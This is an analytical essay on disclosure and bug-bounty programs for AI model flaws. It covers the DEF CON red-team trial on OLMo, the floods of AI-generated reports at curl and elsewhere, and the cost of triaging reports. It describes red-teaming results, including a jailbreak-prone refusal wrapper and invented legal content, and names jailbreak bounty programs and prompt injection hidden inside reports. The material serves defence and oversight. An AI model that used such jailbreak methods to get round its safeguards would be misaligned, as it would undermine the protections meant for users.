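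Shea-Blymyer's report shows what the higher standard involved. He asked OLMo to summarize laws that do not exist, such as a Nevada bill on "AI Sanitation", and OLMo invented their contents. He submitted eight prompts with statistics on how often each succeeded. The judges replied that he was close but needed 20 different prompts, so he wrote 12 more. His report won the prize for best single submission, and the vendor added a warning to the card that the model's answers do not replace professional advice. Farley describes a similar exchange in *GRT2 Review*. He resubmitted a report with nine more prompts, the percentage of incorrect responses, and the part of the card he was contesting.

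The software recorded every prompt and answer, so reporters could not easily hide failed attempts. Spot checks found several reports whose arguments did not match their data. The judges also began to require reports in English because they had trouble grading samples in languages such as Japanese and Korean. That was reasonable for a weekend event, but a permanent program with the same rule could miss the pharmacy chatbot's bad advice in Portuguese.

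#### What the judges accepted and paid

McGregor and colleagues do not say how many reports the judges accepted. They write that the judges sent most reports back at the first stage of review, usually because the reporter had shown one more example of a known failure rather than a systematic flaw. They put the payments at $7,400 from a pool of $10,000, while DEF CON's *Hackers' Almanack* gives a total of $7,850, shared among 48 people. One security engineer earned $2,350, including a $1,000 bonus for the best body of work. After subtracting that bonus, even the larger total would cover at most 13 payments of $500, so no more than 13 of the 200 reports can have earned the higher bounty.

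This doesn't show that the standard was unworkable, because people could learn it, though they needed a lot of help. The same engineer began with single jailbreaks, grew frustrated when the judges rejected them, and won two $500 bounties after several conversations with the judges. McGregor and colleagues say the event would have failed if staff had not been able to work through problems with participants in person.

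The trial provides much less evidence about independent adjudication. Cattell and colleagues had planned for a panel of independent experts to settle disputes, but under AI Village's guidance for participants, appeals went to the event's organizers. McGregor and colleagues describe volunteers who took the participants' side in discussions, but report no rulings by an independent panel. The trial therefore tested how a willing vendor applies its own model card, while the panel is meant mainly to deal with unwilling vendors.

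#### What the organizers say went wrong

The organizers had three months to prepare and combined four pieces of software. None of the four let reporters label outputs as safe or unsafe, so reporters had to explain their judgments in free text.

The system also differed from what the judges expected. When WildGuard flagged a request, the software prompted OLMo again with an instruction to refuse, which did not guarantee a refusal. This made jailbreaks easier, and many reports resulted from this setting. McGregor and colleagues conclude that developers should document the whole system, a proposal already in the framework.

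In *We Need to Integrate and Unify for AI Security*, Cattell reports problems with the standard itself. The organizers struggled to write the model card because no agreed format existed, and the tests behind its promises had gaps. For example, HarmBench, a published set of harmful requests, covered malicious code and copyright violations poorly. His main finding is that judging reports against a documented "contract" like this "doesn't scale". A report may expose a mistake in the model, the card, or the tests that support the card, and a company would find it onerous to work out which by hand each time.

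This is a serious admission from the person who designed the process, though he still wants a disclosure system for AI. He proposes a shared list of uses and restrictions, each with its own tests, from which a developer would choose what to support. This would replace many private standards with a common one. Someone would still have to decide which answers fail the tests, and CSET's *Revisiting AI Red-Teaming* (2024) says judgments about what counts as a failure or a harm are often "deeply subjective".

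AI Village planned a later trial for DEF CON 33 in 2025. According to *Generative Red Team 3*, it would pay for reports of errors and omissions in the tests behind model cards, because the 2024 event had shown that faulty tests could give false assurance. In June 2026, AI Village's website listed the announcement but no results. The 2024 trial is therefore still the best evidence about the process, although it covered two days of reports on one fairly weak model.

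### Narrow promises and unforeseen harms

The vendor responded to the invented laws by adding a warning to the documentation. McGregor and colleagues argue that the warning makes responsible users much less likely to rely on the model for legal work, but they did not measure whether users read model cards. Because of the warning, the next person to report bad legal advice may be describing something the developer has already disclaimed.

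A developer that wanted fewer reports could add such warnings in advance. McGregor and colleagues recommend something similar for honest reasons. They say an organization that is not prepared to judge reports about a use should consider prohibiting that use and training the model to refuse it. Refusal at least protects the user. If a developer only disclaims medical advice and the pharmacy chain still uses the model to give it, customers face the same danger, but the developer is not held responsible for a flaw.

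What counts as a valid report depends largely on whether the card lists forbidden uses or supported ones. If it lists forbidden uses, every other use is open to reports until the developer adds another exclusion. If it lists supported uses, the standard is clearer, but every unlisted use is excluded from the start. McGregor and colleagues think a mixture is probably best.

The "common use" clause proposed by Cattell and colleagues would limit this kind of avoidance by bringing widespread uses into scope. But applying it requires data on how people use the model, which the developer is often best placed to know. Commercial pressure may also help, since a company cannot easily sell a health assistant while disclaiming health advice. An appeals panel could strengthen this pressure by reading a company's advertisements alongside its model card.

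Unforeseen harms are harder to deal with. If a developer has never thought about flattery, its card probably makes no promise about flattery that a report could show was broken. A program can accept the report as a violation of an implied policy, but the reviewer then has to judge what the developer implied, and the card was supposed to make that judgment unnecessary.

The organizers of the 2024 trial avoided this problem by paying people to find omissions. They deliberately published a thin model card and suggested gaps to look for, such as whether the model was toxic toward Māori people or safe for planning a scuba dive. They generally required a report to advance an "understanding of safety", which is a much looser standard than showing a departure from the card. By Shea-Blymyer's account, the card did not mention legal advice, so his winning report exposed an omission more than a departure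 from the card.

Cattell and colleagues also address harms that arise from a common use outside the card. Their panel can weigh how severe and widespread such a harm is and recommend public disclosure. This seems sensible, but the panel would be making the kind of value judgment predicted in the objection.

The objection's claim that most reports would require such judgments is weaker. Nobody has counted how many would, and many behaviors are flaws on almost any view of what a model should do, such as inventing a law or giving false reassurance about a dangerous combination of drugs. A developer could act on reports like these without first settling what political neutrality means. It could also record disputed reports without ruling on them, and a few hundred complaints about the same refusal would be a good reason to write down a policy.

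## The argument from a flood of low-quality reports

The flood objection is that flaw reports take so little effort to produce that a broad-scope program would receive too many weak ones. Anyone can get a chatbot to say something regrettable and send in the transcript. A program limited to security vulnerabilities can dismiss most of these transcripts as out of scope, but a program that accepts every kind of flaw cannot. A few hundred complaints about the same refusal can help a developer write a policy, but staff would have to read them and many other weak or repetitive reports while serious ones waited.

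Security researchers who advised on FLARE-AI told Longpre and colleagues that reports with small variations in the prompt or output could flood the system. The rest of the objection is mostly inferred from ordinary software, where maintainers (the people who look after a project's code) have complained since 2025 about a surge of reports written with AI. Their experience supports the objection only if the same causes would affect reporting on chatbots.

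### What happened at curl

The best-documented surge is at curl, a free program and code library for transferring data over the internet. Daniel Stenberg founded curl almost thirty years ago and is still a lead developer. In *The pressure*, he repeats the project's usual estimate that curl has 30 billion installations, in phones, cars, televisions and much else.

From April 2019, curl ran a bounty through HackerOne that worked well for several years. Researchers earned more than $100,000 for 87 confirmed vulnerabilities, and over 15% of submissions described a real one. In 2025 the number of reports doubled and the confirmed share fell below 5%. Stenberg blamed "AI slop", meaning AI-generated text that the reporter hasn't checked. He also thought that human reporters were doing worse work and that many tried to present minor findings as critical.

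Stenberg told Computer Weekly in *Vulnerability reports* that bad reports used to be easy to spot, but the new ones were long, detailed and plausible, and their inconsistencies could take a while to notice. When he asked a follow-up question, some reporters pasted it into a chatbot and sent back the answer. Stenberg wrote in *[Daniel's week] January 16, 2026* that seven reports had arrived within 16 hours in mid-January. Some described real bugs, but none described a vulnerability.

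Curl ended its bug bounty at the end of that month. According to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop*, the project's notice said that a bounty gives people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith. The project also moved its reporting channel to GitHub, which hosts its code.

| Period | Reward and channel | Reports received | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
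|---|---|---|---|
| Before 2025 | Bounty, HackerOne | Fairly stable for years | Over 15% |
| 2025 | Bounty, HackerOne | About twice as many as in 2024 | Under 5% |
| February 2026 | No bounty, GitHub | Fewer | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No bounty, HackerOne | About twice the 2025 rate | 15–16% |

The lull in February was short and hard to interpret. Stenberg (2026), in *[Daniel's week] February 12, 2026*, noted that reports had become less frequent but that slop had already reached the new inbox. He suspected that some reporters hadn't found the new address yet. On March 1, the project went back to HackerOne without restoring the bounty. It moved because GitHub's tool sent whole reports by ordinary email, had no labels for marking slop, and gave the team no way to publish rejected reports, which curl does for transparency.

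Reports kept coming after the project stopped paying for them, in greater numbers than before. In *High-Quality Chaos*, Stenberg (2026) wrote in April that the rate was about double that of 2025, that nearly every report showed signs of AI, and that most were now very good. He doesn't credit the end of payment for the improvement. When a reader asked what he had changed, he replied under his username, bagder, that "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". The project had dropped its bounty and switched platforms twice within about a month, while AI tools were improving, so nobody can separate the effects. But the case does show that a program can stop paying and still receive more reports than ever.

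Better reports also didn't reduce the work. Before the middle of 2026, curl was receiving more than one report a day, four to five times the 2024 rate. If it had received 100 reports in 2024, 15 of them describing real vulnerabilities, Stenberg's figures would imply about 200 reports in 2025, with fewer than 10 real, and put curl on track for 400 to 500 in 2026, with 60 to 80 real. Reports describing no vulnerability would have risen from 85 in 2024 to more than 190 in 2025, and would be on track for 340 to 420 in 2026, even though the confirmed share had fully recovered.

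Many of these reports resemble the first batch the project received, in November 2026, after signing up for a service in which Anthropic scans open-source code. The batch contained 45 claimed vulnerabilities. Stenberg writes in *curl on OSS-Scanner* that the maintainers confirmed five, classed 36 as ordinary bugs, and found no real problem in the other four. The change recommended in one of those four would have created the vulnerability it was meant to prevent. Many of the ordinary bugs involved combinations of settings that no user was likely to try.

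So curl's problem shifted from false reports to true but unimportant ones. Reports about model behavior would probably resemble curl's recent reports more than the false ones from 2025. If a user sends a transcript of a chatbot being rude, the chatbot usually was rude, but the rudeness doesn't matter much or 300 people have already reported it. The judges at the 2024 DEF CON trial sent back most reports for roughly this reason.

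### Duplicates, proof rules and a freeze

In May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who created the Linux kernel, described its private security mailing list as "almost entirely unmanageable". Help Net Security's *AI is drowning software maintainers in junk security reports* quotes his explanation that different people were finding the same bugs with the same tools. New kernel documentation, quoted in Slashdot's *Linus Torvalds*, adds that several researchers often report such a bug on the same day. People who write to a private list can't see that someone else has already reported the bug. According to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports have made Linux*, Torvalds called the private list a waste of everybody's time for these reports, and the project was switching to a public system.

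GitHub tightened the rules of the bounty program for its own products the same month. Jarom Brown, a security engineer there, complained of reports that had no working demonstration, described attacks that made sense only in theory, or covered findings GitHub had already publicly listed as ineligible. A complete report must now include a working demonstration of the attack (a proof of concept) and show a concrete effect on security.

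Google went further and stopped accepting reports of product vulnerabilities through the bounty for its open-source software, which includes the programming language Go, from October 1, 2026. It attributed the decision to a rise in automated submissions, "the vast majority of which are not valid" (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *AI slop submissions force Google to freeze its open-source bug bounty*). Google pointed researchers to its other reward programs and promised an update in early 2027.

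Google's complaint is hard to reconcile with Stenberg's statement that made-up reports to curl have practically vanished since the spring. Part of the explanation may be that Google was still paying for reports and curl was not. But payment can't explain everything, because figures HackerOne gave Stenberg for the year before he closed his bounty showed flat or slightly falling volumes at other open-source programs that paid, including Ruby, Node and Rails, while curl's rose sharply. By April 2026, people from more than two dozen projects, including Ruby, were telling him in an informal poll that they saw the same trend as curl. High report volumes seem to have spread to more projects as the tools improved, and rewards seem to have affected how many of the reports were junk.

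### Whether a wider scope would make it worse

All these programs asked only for security vulnerabilities, yet they still received a flood of low-quality reports. A scope rule lets staff close an out-of-scope report quickly, but it doesn't stop anyone from sending one, as GitHub found with its list of ineligible findings. HackerOne told Computer Weekly that a clear scope reduces noise but is not enough alone. Katie Moussouris, who pioneered bug bounties at Microsoft and in the US government, says limiting scope is never the answer to a program that can't keep up, because attackers ignore the limits.

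A narrow scope may make reports worse. If a program accepts only vulnerabilities, people who find ordinary bugs have a reason to call them vulnerabilities. Earlier in 2026, about 43% of the reports in curl's vulnerability channel described what Stenberg calls "just a bug". A broad-scope program could let people report a model's bad answer without inventing a security angle for it. Some would still exaggerate to get attention. This argument is a conjecture, but it is at least as plausible as the claim that a narrow scope keeps poor reports out.

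The objection is stronger when applied to the number of possible reporters. Anyone who uses a chatbot can find a flaw in it, whereas finding one in curl requires reading C code or running a tool that does. If a chatbot has 100 million users and one in 10,000 sends a report each month, the developer receives 10,000 reports a month, or more than 300 a day. Stenberg's team felt overwhelmed by little more than one a day. A large AI company has far more staff than curl, but probably not 300 times as many people who can judge a report.

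FLARE-AI could add to this flood by letting reporters send one report to many organizations in a single step. Warning ten companies used to mean filling in ten forms, and the tedium must have deterred careless reporters as well as careful ones. The shortcut is clearly useful for a serious transferable flaw, but dozens of organizations may each have to work out that a complaint is trivial.

The problem may be more manageable than one would expect from these numbers, for two reasons. First, developers already invite many of these reports, through channels such as Google's feedback function and OpenAI's model-behavior form. A broad-scope program would change how developers handle such complaints, and the main danger is that staff would put them in the same queue as a report of leaked prescriptions. Second, FLARE-AI's opening questions could separate the two kinds of report, at least roughly,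 if reporters answer them accurately.

The other is that many claims about model behavior are easy to check. Disproving a plausible but false claim about curl's code could take a maintainer a long time. But if a reporter claims that a certain prompt makes a chatbot recommend a dangerous pair of drugs, a program can send the prompt a hundred times and count the answers before any employee reads the report. This would catch most invented reports. It works less well if the behavior appeared deep in a long conversation or in a version of the model that the developer has since replaced. People also still have to do the hardest part, which is deciding whether the answer was harmful and whether anyone needs to act on it.

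The available figures on reports about model behavior are limited. Mozilla's bounty program, 0DIN, rewards jailbreaks, and its public overview lists disclosed flaws and ranks researchers by accepted submissions, but it doesn't give the number of reports received or rejected. HackerOne says that valid reports of AI vulnerabilities have risen by 210%, but it gives no starting number and leaves out invalid reports. Google's count of reports on generative AI comes from a year when it excluded jailbreaks. The DEF CON trial accepted them, but its participants had come to a hacker conference and could win money. These sources don't show how many ordinary users would report an ordinary bad answer to a permanent program.

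### Whether poor reports crowd out good ones

Shubham Shah, a well-known security researcher who co-founded Assetnote, said organizations now take far longer to review legitimate reports and fix the flaws, Help Net Security reported. He said he could not see himself continuing to send his best work to certain programs, some of which he had helped for a decade, because they could not tell him apart from someone with no credibility. If researchers like Shah leave, the average quality of the remaining reports will fall further.

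Events at curl suggest the opposite. On September 15, 2026, Luna Tong of Anthropic reported a flaw that could, under rare conditions, let a malicious server run its own code on a user's machine. It was only the third flaw the project had rated high-severity since 2021. The maintainers had been under heavy pressure from reports for most of the year, yet Stenberg says they confirmed this one within hours and brought the next release forward by two weeks. A team can evidently still spot a serious report among many others if it reads them all promptly. At curl, this took long working days and left little time for anything else, which is partly why the maintainers refused all vulnerability reports in July.

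Tong's report is also a reason not to refuse all reports made with AI, because she found the flaw with Anthropic's scanner. When people urge Stenberg to ignore such reports, he answers that users stay exposed to a real vulnerability no matter who or what found it.

### Ways to limit the volume

Measures meant to stop bad reports have caused some of the clearest harm to good ones. Apple now caps the number of reports a researcher can submit and imposes a 30-day cooldown, according to The Decoder's *A real macOS flaw worth $200K went unreported*, which relays an account in the *Financial Times*. Bynario, an Italian startup, used ChatGPT to find a macOS flaw that could give an attacker full control of a computer, but could not report it because Apple had blocked the startup from submitting more reports. Bynario's chief executive estimated the flaw's black-market value at $100,000 to $200,000.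 Apple has since contacted Bynario.

A quota applies regardless of merit, so it tends to hit productive researchers first. Apple lets people request a higher limit, which helps those who plan ahead. If severe flaws were exempt, almost everyone would claim the exemption. Stenberg says researchers basically never understate a problem. Quotas would suit AI flaws particularly badly if each example counted as a report. Someone who tested the pharmacy chatbot in forty languages would hit the limit long before finishing. Accepting all forty results as one report would avoid this and also save the program's staff time.

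A broad-scope program loses less than a software project does when it stops paying for reports, because a developer can accept reports of bad answers without offering money for them. Michael Daniel, who heads the Cyber Threat Alliance, an industry group, told Computer Weekly that bounties used to compensate people for skill and effort, and that AI tools are undermining this assumption. He would lower the payments. Moussouris doubts that this is enough, since even a modest reward can be worth pursuing when an AI system does the work. Stenberg regretted losing the bounty because it had attracted full-time experts who choose projects that pay. These points favor paying only for flaws that take real skill to find, such as the universal jailbreaks in OpenAI's private campaigns.

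Stenberg also considered charging a small fee to submit a report but decided against it. Handling international payments and refunds would create more work, and a fee would deter some people with genuine findings. It would presumably deter nearly all of the pharmacy's customers, who have no professional reason to report anything.

Proof requirements like GitHub's are a sensible response to invented reports, but they are becoming less effective against trivial ones. Stenberg says writing a working demonstration used to be the hard part of a report, and now takes "a prompt or two". Anthropic's 45 findings came with demonstrations, but only five were vulnerabilities. Proving that a chatbot did something once is even easier. The failure rates that the DEF CON judges wanted are more useful than a single example. A reporter could use an AI system to help produce those too, but the developer would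 at least receive a measurement.

A strict proof rule could shut out reports like Uzonyi's, which a reviewer closed as not reproducible before OpenAI confirmed a fault. A program could reasonably require a failure rate from someone who claims that a model has a general tendency, and waive that requirement when a report describes a possible leak of private data.

Reputation systems would address Shah's complaint most directly. HackerOne scores researchers on their record, and GitHub warned that reports in ineligible categories may now lower a reporter's score. Stenberg would like a reporting platform to let him set limits by account age and submission rate, and he expects to rely more on shared knowledge of how reporters have behaved elsewhere. But most people who report to curl have never done so before. A Portuguese speaker who notices bad advice about medicines won't have a record either,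 and an anonymous reporter can't build one. It therefore makes more sense to use reputation to decide which reports to read first than which to accept.

The curl project has also tried sharing the work. Since October 26, 2026, it has asked people to submit vulnerabilities of low or medium severity in public, where other reporters can see them and volunteers can help assess them. More than 90% of submissions in recent years fell below high severity. Stenberg concedes that public reporting gives attackers slightly more time to exploit a weakness, and that each report still takes as much work. Public handling would suit reports of flattery or slanted summaries, which give an attacker little to use, much better than reports of new jailbreaks.

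None of these measures deals with near-identical prompts. The researchers who warned Longpre and colleagues about them suggested software that compares reports by meaning, since a check for exact copies would miss a jailbreak with a few words changed. Such software typically converts each text into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, and flags any pair whose lists differ by less than a chosen amount.

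The distance is hard to choose because similar wording doesn't reliably indicate a shared cause. 0DIN has disclosed jailbreaks named after an academic lab protocol, an interactive lab worksheet and a lab inventory simulator. They may exploit a single weakness that one round of training would reduce, or three separate ones, and the prompts alone may not show which. Conversely, one gap in the training data might produce the same bad advice about two drugs in Portuguese and in Galician, while the software treats the reports as unrelated.

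Mistakes of this kind do less damage if the program groups similar reports and keeps them all. Maintainers learn little new about a curl bug from a second report, but fifty reports of the same bad medical advice, each worded differently, are evidence that the problem is general, which a single transcript can't establish. The evidence is rough because people rarely report good answers, but it could help a developer decide where to run a proper test.

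Detecting duplicates requires someone to keep the earlier reports. FLARE-AI stores nothing by default, so each recipient would need to compare new reports with its own collection. Five developers could each receive the same jailbreak ten times without knowing that the others had received it too.

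## The argument from the cost of triage

The objection from triage is that checking even a modest number of sincere reports may take more skilled work than the useful ones are worth. No developer has argued this in full, so the objection is mostly inferred from the narrow scopes of their programs, although Anthropic has cited its capacity to reply to explain one restriction on its bounty.

### The work in one report

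Suppose the pharmacy's Portuguese-speaking customer notices the bad advice about two drugs and sends the model's developer a screenshot. An analyst first has to find out which system produced the answer. Longpre and colleagues give the example of Claude, which comes in several families, versions and modes, and which people can use through Anthropic's website, its API or another company's product. Developers told the researchers that they need to know the model, the version, the access route and, because local laws differ, the reporter's location. Most forms collect only the model's name, and the customer may not know even that, because she saw only the pharmacy's logo.

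Next, the analyst tries to reproduce the answer, which may require the pharmacy's system prompt and the earlier messages in the conversation. If the answer appears again, the analyst has to estimate how often it occurs.

Judging severity takes other skills. Someone who knows about medicines has to say how dangerous the combination is, and someone who reads Portuguese has to confirm what the chatbot told her.

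The analyst then looks for earlier reports of the same flaw and finds the team responsible for handling it. Developers asked FLARE-AI's designers for clear routes to the developers' separate teams for security, privacy, user support, safeguards and safety. OpenAI warns that staff may move a report between its security and safety bounties, so someone has to redirect reports even within one company.

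Analysts do much the same for ordinary software. Elastic, which makes search and security software, says in *Agents vs. agents* (2026) that a senior engineer spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report. Nobody has published a comparable figure for reports of model behavior. Some must be quicker to check because the analyst only has to type a question, but a claim about medicines or demographic bias could easily take a day.

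### Why varying answers raise the cost

A language model usually chooses its words partly at random, so the same question can get a good answer once and a bad one the next time. In its review of its first year of AI bounties, Google wrote that staff sometimes couldn't reproduce a problem even from a well-written report with a clear screen recording. Closely related models can respond differently, and further training can make a problem disappear and return. When staff can't reproduce a problem, they can't tell whether they made a mistake, the reporter did, or the behavior "just happens about once every hundred times".

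If the chatbot gives the dangerous answer in 2% of runs and each run is independent, the chance of seeing no dangerous answer in *n* runs is 0.98ⁿ. For at least a 95% chance of seeing one or more, 0.98ⁿ must be no more than 0.05. An analyst therefore needs *n* ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.98) ≈ 148.3, or 149 runs.

| True rate of the behavior (assumed) | Runs needed for a 95% chance of seeing it once |
|---|---|
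| 50% | 5 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 2% | 149 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If the behavior occurs in 2% of runs, a hundred runs would miss it about 13% of the time. Even 149 clean runs would only make a rate as high as 2% unlikely, which doesn't refute the customer's report. At a rate of 1%, 50,000 customers asking about these drugs would still get about 500 dangerous answers. Measuring the rate is harder than confirming that the behavior exists, since three bad answers in 149 runs would fit a true rate anywhere from about 0.4% to nearly 6%.

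A computer can do the runs with little human effort, but someone has to read the results. Assuming one minute per answer, a Portuguese reader would need about two and a half hours to read 149 answers. A second model could do the first reading, but a person would still need to check a sample of its assessments.

The calculation also assumes that the analyst has recreated the conditions in which the customer got the bad advice. If the customer was using an older version of the model, or an earlier message set off the advice, the analyst could run the question ten thousand times and never reproduce it. Google said it would look for ways to collect the technical details needed for reproduction while protecting users' privacy. Those details would probably save more work than extra runs would.

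OpenAI limits triage work in its safety bounty by requiring attacks that hijack an agent to work at least half the time. Staff testing an attack that meets this threshold have about a 97% chance of seeing it work within five runs. The rule makes sense for a bounty, but how often an attack works is a poor guide to how much harm it can do. An attack that works 2% of the time would still hijack about 20,000 agents if someone tried it once on each of a million agents.

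### What a useful report costs

If a program receives 100 reports that each take an hour to check, and 15% are valid (roughly the share that curl saw in its better years), staff spend 100 hours to get 15 findings, or 6 hours and 40 minutes per finding. If the program instead receives 200 reports and 5% are valid, staff spend 200 hours to get 10 findings, or 20 hours per finding, which is three times as long.

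Whether 20 hours is too much depends on what a finding is worth, and Google's review gives a rough guide. Google paid just over $50,000 for reports on generative AI that year, or roughly $2,000 for each report that led to a change. Also assuming that an analyst's hour costs $100, 20 hours of triage would add another $2,000. The program would be expensive, but a company might reasonably pay for it if the findings resembled those that Google accepted.

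The cost of triage would be much harder to justify if most of the findings were rude answers. The objection is therefore strongest where few reports are valid and the valid ones are minor. An average cost per finding doesn't account for how serious the findings are, and a single report that prevents a poisoning could justify a year of triage.

A program can reduce triage time by discarding some reports before anyone checks them fully. If 5% of 1,000 reports are valid, a filter that keeps 90% of the valid reports and 20% of the invalid ones would leave 45 valid reports and 190 invalid ones, or 235 in total. At an hour each, the full checks would take 235 hours instead of 1,000, and the checking time per valid report found would fall from 20 hours to just over five.

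The program would lose five valid findings, one for every 153 hours saved. If those five are complaints about flattery, other users will probably send more, but if one resembles Uzonyi's report of what looked like a stranger's medical information, the time saved would not justify losing it. Staff would also struggle to notice these mistakes, because a random recheck of 100 of the 765 discarded reports would find fewer than one valid report on average.

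### Long forms and short forms

Developers wanted a longer form than reporters did, because getting better information at the start could save them some of this work. Existing forms vary widely in length. Longpre and colleagues counted seven fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form, four of them compulsory, and 53 on the form for MITRE ATLAS. CISA requires up to 20. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that too many compulsory fields would discourage people from reporting at all.

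As a compromise, FLARE-AI has six required fields plus conditional questions. Its designers added an "unknown" option after reporters pointed out that people might otherwise choose the wrong model. Its software can suggest recipients and send a report to a particular team, which could save the analyst a step.

The compromise leaves the most laborious steps largely to the recipient. Reporters may omit instructions for reproducing the flaw, measurements of how often it occurs, and the session identifier, which lets a developer find the conversation in its logs. A reporter who completes only the required fields may save ten minutes but add several hours to an analyst's work. The session identifier seems the best field to encourage more strongly, because a customer needs no expertise to copy it and the logs could show the analyst the model version and the earlier messages. It can also expose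 everything else the customer typed, so the developer would need her permission to look.

Longpre and colleagues accept that some recipients will have to write back with questions, but recipients can't do this if the reporter leaves out the optional contact details. The form's effect on triage is still unmeasured. One useful test would be to submit the same flaws through the short and long versions and time the analysts who receive them.

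### Anthropic's invitation rule

Anthropic has come closest to making the cost objection openly. In August 2024, it announced a bounty for universal jailbreaks that would begin as invitation-only. *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* said this would let the company refine its processes and give timely, constructive feedback, and that it planned to open the program more broadly later. Anthropic (2025) again cited timely feedback as the reason for restricting the next round, in May 2025. By March 2026, the program had become ongoing, but people still had to apply and wait for an invitation (Anthropic, *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, 2026).

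The program's design reduces the work involved in nearly every step. Participants get free access to a copy of the latest protected model, so staff know which system each participant tested. Everyone tries to get answers to the same set of harmful biological questions, and staff use a rubric to grade how detailed and accurate the answers are. Admitting only selected people limits the number of submissions and probably improves their quality.

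Anthropic's choice is decent evidence that prompt, individual replies are expensive, even for a wealthy company. It is weaker evidence that the costs of open reporting outweigh its benefits. Anthropic said it was concerned about the speed of its feedback, and its announcements include no figures on response times or staff hours. The program also asks for unusually dangerous material, which could be a reason to choose participants carefully whatever triage costs.

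The rule excludes people who have no record of finding jailbreaks. The confidentiality agreement is likely to deter academics too, since participants need Anthropic's consent to publish even a jailbreak the company has resolved. The scope excludes reports of bad medical advice, bias and flattery, however well someone documents them.

Anthropic does have an open, broad-scope channel for such reports. Its ordinary security bounty excludes jailbreaks, harmful content and hallucinations, but Anthropic asks people who find them to email enough detail for staff to replicate the problem. The 2024 announcement offered timely feedback to participants but not to people who wrote to the safety address. A company can limit the work of running such a channel by answering selectively, but the Portuguese-speaking customer might never learn whether anyone read her message.

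### Automated triage in 2026

If software could do most of the checking, the assumed hour per report would be far too high. Elastic provides the most detailed evidence from a working program. Its bounty program received over 1,390 reports in the first half of 2026, more than in 2024 and 2025 combined, and the company built a system around Claude to assess them.

HackerOne's AI screens the reports first. Elastic's system then works out what the reporter claims, whether a realistic attacker would gain anything, how severe the flaw is, and whether it is worth testing. A separate review assesses the report before comparing its result with the first analysis. The system rejects about 70% of reports at this stage. It can test others in a temporary copy of the product, and a person makes every final decision.

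Elastic says computing costs about $2 for a typical report. On 764 old reports, the system agreed with the staff's decisions 85% of the time. Most reports to such programs are invalid, so that figure is less impressive than it sounds. If 15% of a program's reports were valid, software that rejected every report would also agree with staff 85% of the time. On a sample of 300 reports, Elastic raised the system's precision, the share of reports it judged valid that were valid, from 52% to 68%. Elastic gives no figure for valid reports that the system wrongly rejected, and it has not yet published the system's accuracy on new reports.

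A study of a general-purpose model used without such preparation was less encouraging. In *From Reviewers' Lens*, Zheng, Zhou and colleagues (2025) collected 9,942 public HackerOne reports, 1,400 of them invalid, and had models classify a test set of these reports as valid or invalid. GPT-5 was right 82% of the time, compared with 86% for simply calling every report valid. It recognized only 28% of the invalid reports, while RoBERTa, an older and much smaller model that the researchers trained on HackerOne reports, recognized 43%.

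The table applies these results to the earlier example of 1,000 reports, 50 of them valid, at an hour per remaining report.

| Filter | Reports left to check | Valid reports kept | Hours per finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 50 | 20 |
| The assumed filter | 235 | 45 | 5.2 |
| GPT-5, at the rates found by Zheng and colleagues | About 734 | About 46 | 16 |
| RoBERTa, at the rates found by Zheng and colleagues | About 594 | About 48 | 12 |

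These rates may not hold for a queue in which nearly all reports are invalid, because companies mostly publish the valid ones. Still, the assumed filter looks optimistic for a model with no knowledge of the product. Giving the models a list of common reasons for rejection made them more consistent. Elastic found that information about how often it had accepted each type of report helped more than any other change. Nitu, in *AI Scales Bug Bounty Reports. Product Knowledge Scales Triage*, reached a similar view at the software company Splunk, where people also make the final decision.

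Judging severity is harder to automate. In *Narratives Mislead*, Feng, Li and Zhang (2026) asked eight models to rate 240 reports for which vendors and researchers had already agreed on a score under CVSS, the standard severity scale for software vulnerabilities. With prompting alone, the best model chose the correct level for just under 50% of reports, while always answering "medium" would have scored 39%. When they were wrong, the models usually rated severity too high. With a worked example in the prompt, no model recognized more than one of the 25 low-severity reports.

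Feng and colleagues suggest a good reason for this. One plausible route to serious harm is enough for a high score, but a low score requires ruling out worse routes, and a report rarely contains enough information to do that. The main test used older models, such as GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, so current ones may do better. But when the researchers tried a frontier model on four reports, it also inferred an account takeover that one reporter had not claimed. Two published severity ratings disagreed on three of those four reports, so the standard for judging the model's scores was also unreliable.

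Triage of model behavior would be easier to automate in one respect, because software can send a question to a chatbot 149 times without building a test environment. It would be harder in others, partly because a developer that opens a broad-scope program has no past decisions about flattery or slanted summaries for a system to learn from. A jailbreak report also contains text written to manipulate a language model, which may work on the model reading the report. Elastic considers hostile instructions in reports the most likely attack on its system, so it doesn't let the model send messages or open tickets itself.

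Even so, automation considerably weakens this objection. Elastic expects its engineers to reach a decision in minutes once they have the system's analysis. Assuming a person needs ten minutes per report, the 200 reports at 5% validity would take about 33 hours, or a little over three hours per finding, plus about $400 for computing. The better program in the earlier example, which checked everything by hand, needed twice as much human time per finding.

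### Who should pay

The same check can cost one party much more than another. *Demystifying the Mythos or Disrupting Bugonomics?* (2026), a paper on the economics of finding software flaws with AI, separates the finder's costs of generating, validating and demonstrating a finding from the recipient's cost of triage. It calculates the triage cost from the number of findings, the hours each one takes, and the hourly cost of the person doing the work. A finder who documents tests carefully can reduce those hours, but the recipient still has to confirm the result.

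OpenAI's 50% rule and the DEF CON judges' demand for 20 prompts both move work to the reporter. That is fair to ask of a professional who hopes for a bounty, but the pharmacy's customer can't expect one. Doing 149 runs would take her an afternoon, and she would perhaps lose her account if the developer mistook the test for abuse. A program that required this of every reporter would lose many of the people broad scope is meant to reach.

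The developer can usually do the testing at the lowest cost because it has the logs, the old model versions and the computing power. It also earns money from the model, and paying for triage gives it a reason to prevent flaws before release. This arrangement suits large companies better than small ones. A pharmacy chain that rents its model has nobody to run the tests, and Longpre and colleagues warn that smaller developers may find it harder to connect their systems to FLARE-AI's machine-readable reports.

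A shared center, such as the Disclosure Coordination Center that Longpre and Appel want, makes the most sense for transferable flaws. Suppose reporters send each of 100 reports to ten developers, 15 of the reports are valid, and every check takes an hour. If the developers work separately, they spend 1,000 hours in total. If a center checks all 100 reports and forwards only the valid ones, it spends 100 hours and the developers spend 150. For a flaw in one company's product, the center would add a step and would lack the company's logs. It would also need money, and if that came mainly from developers, reporters might doubt its independence when it rejected their claims.

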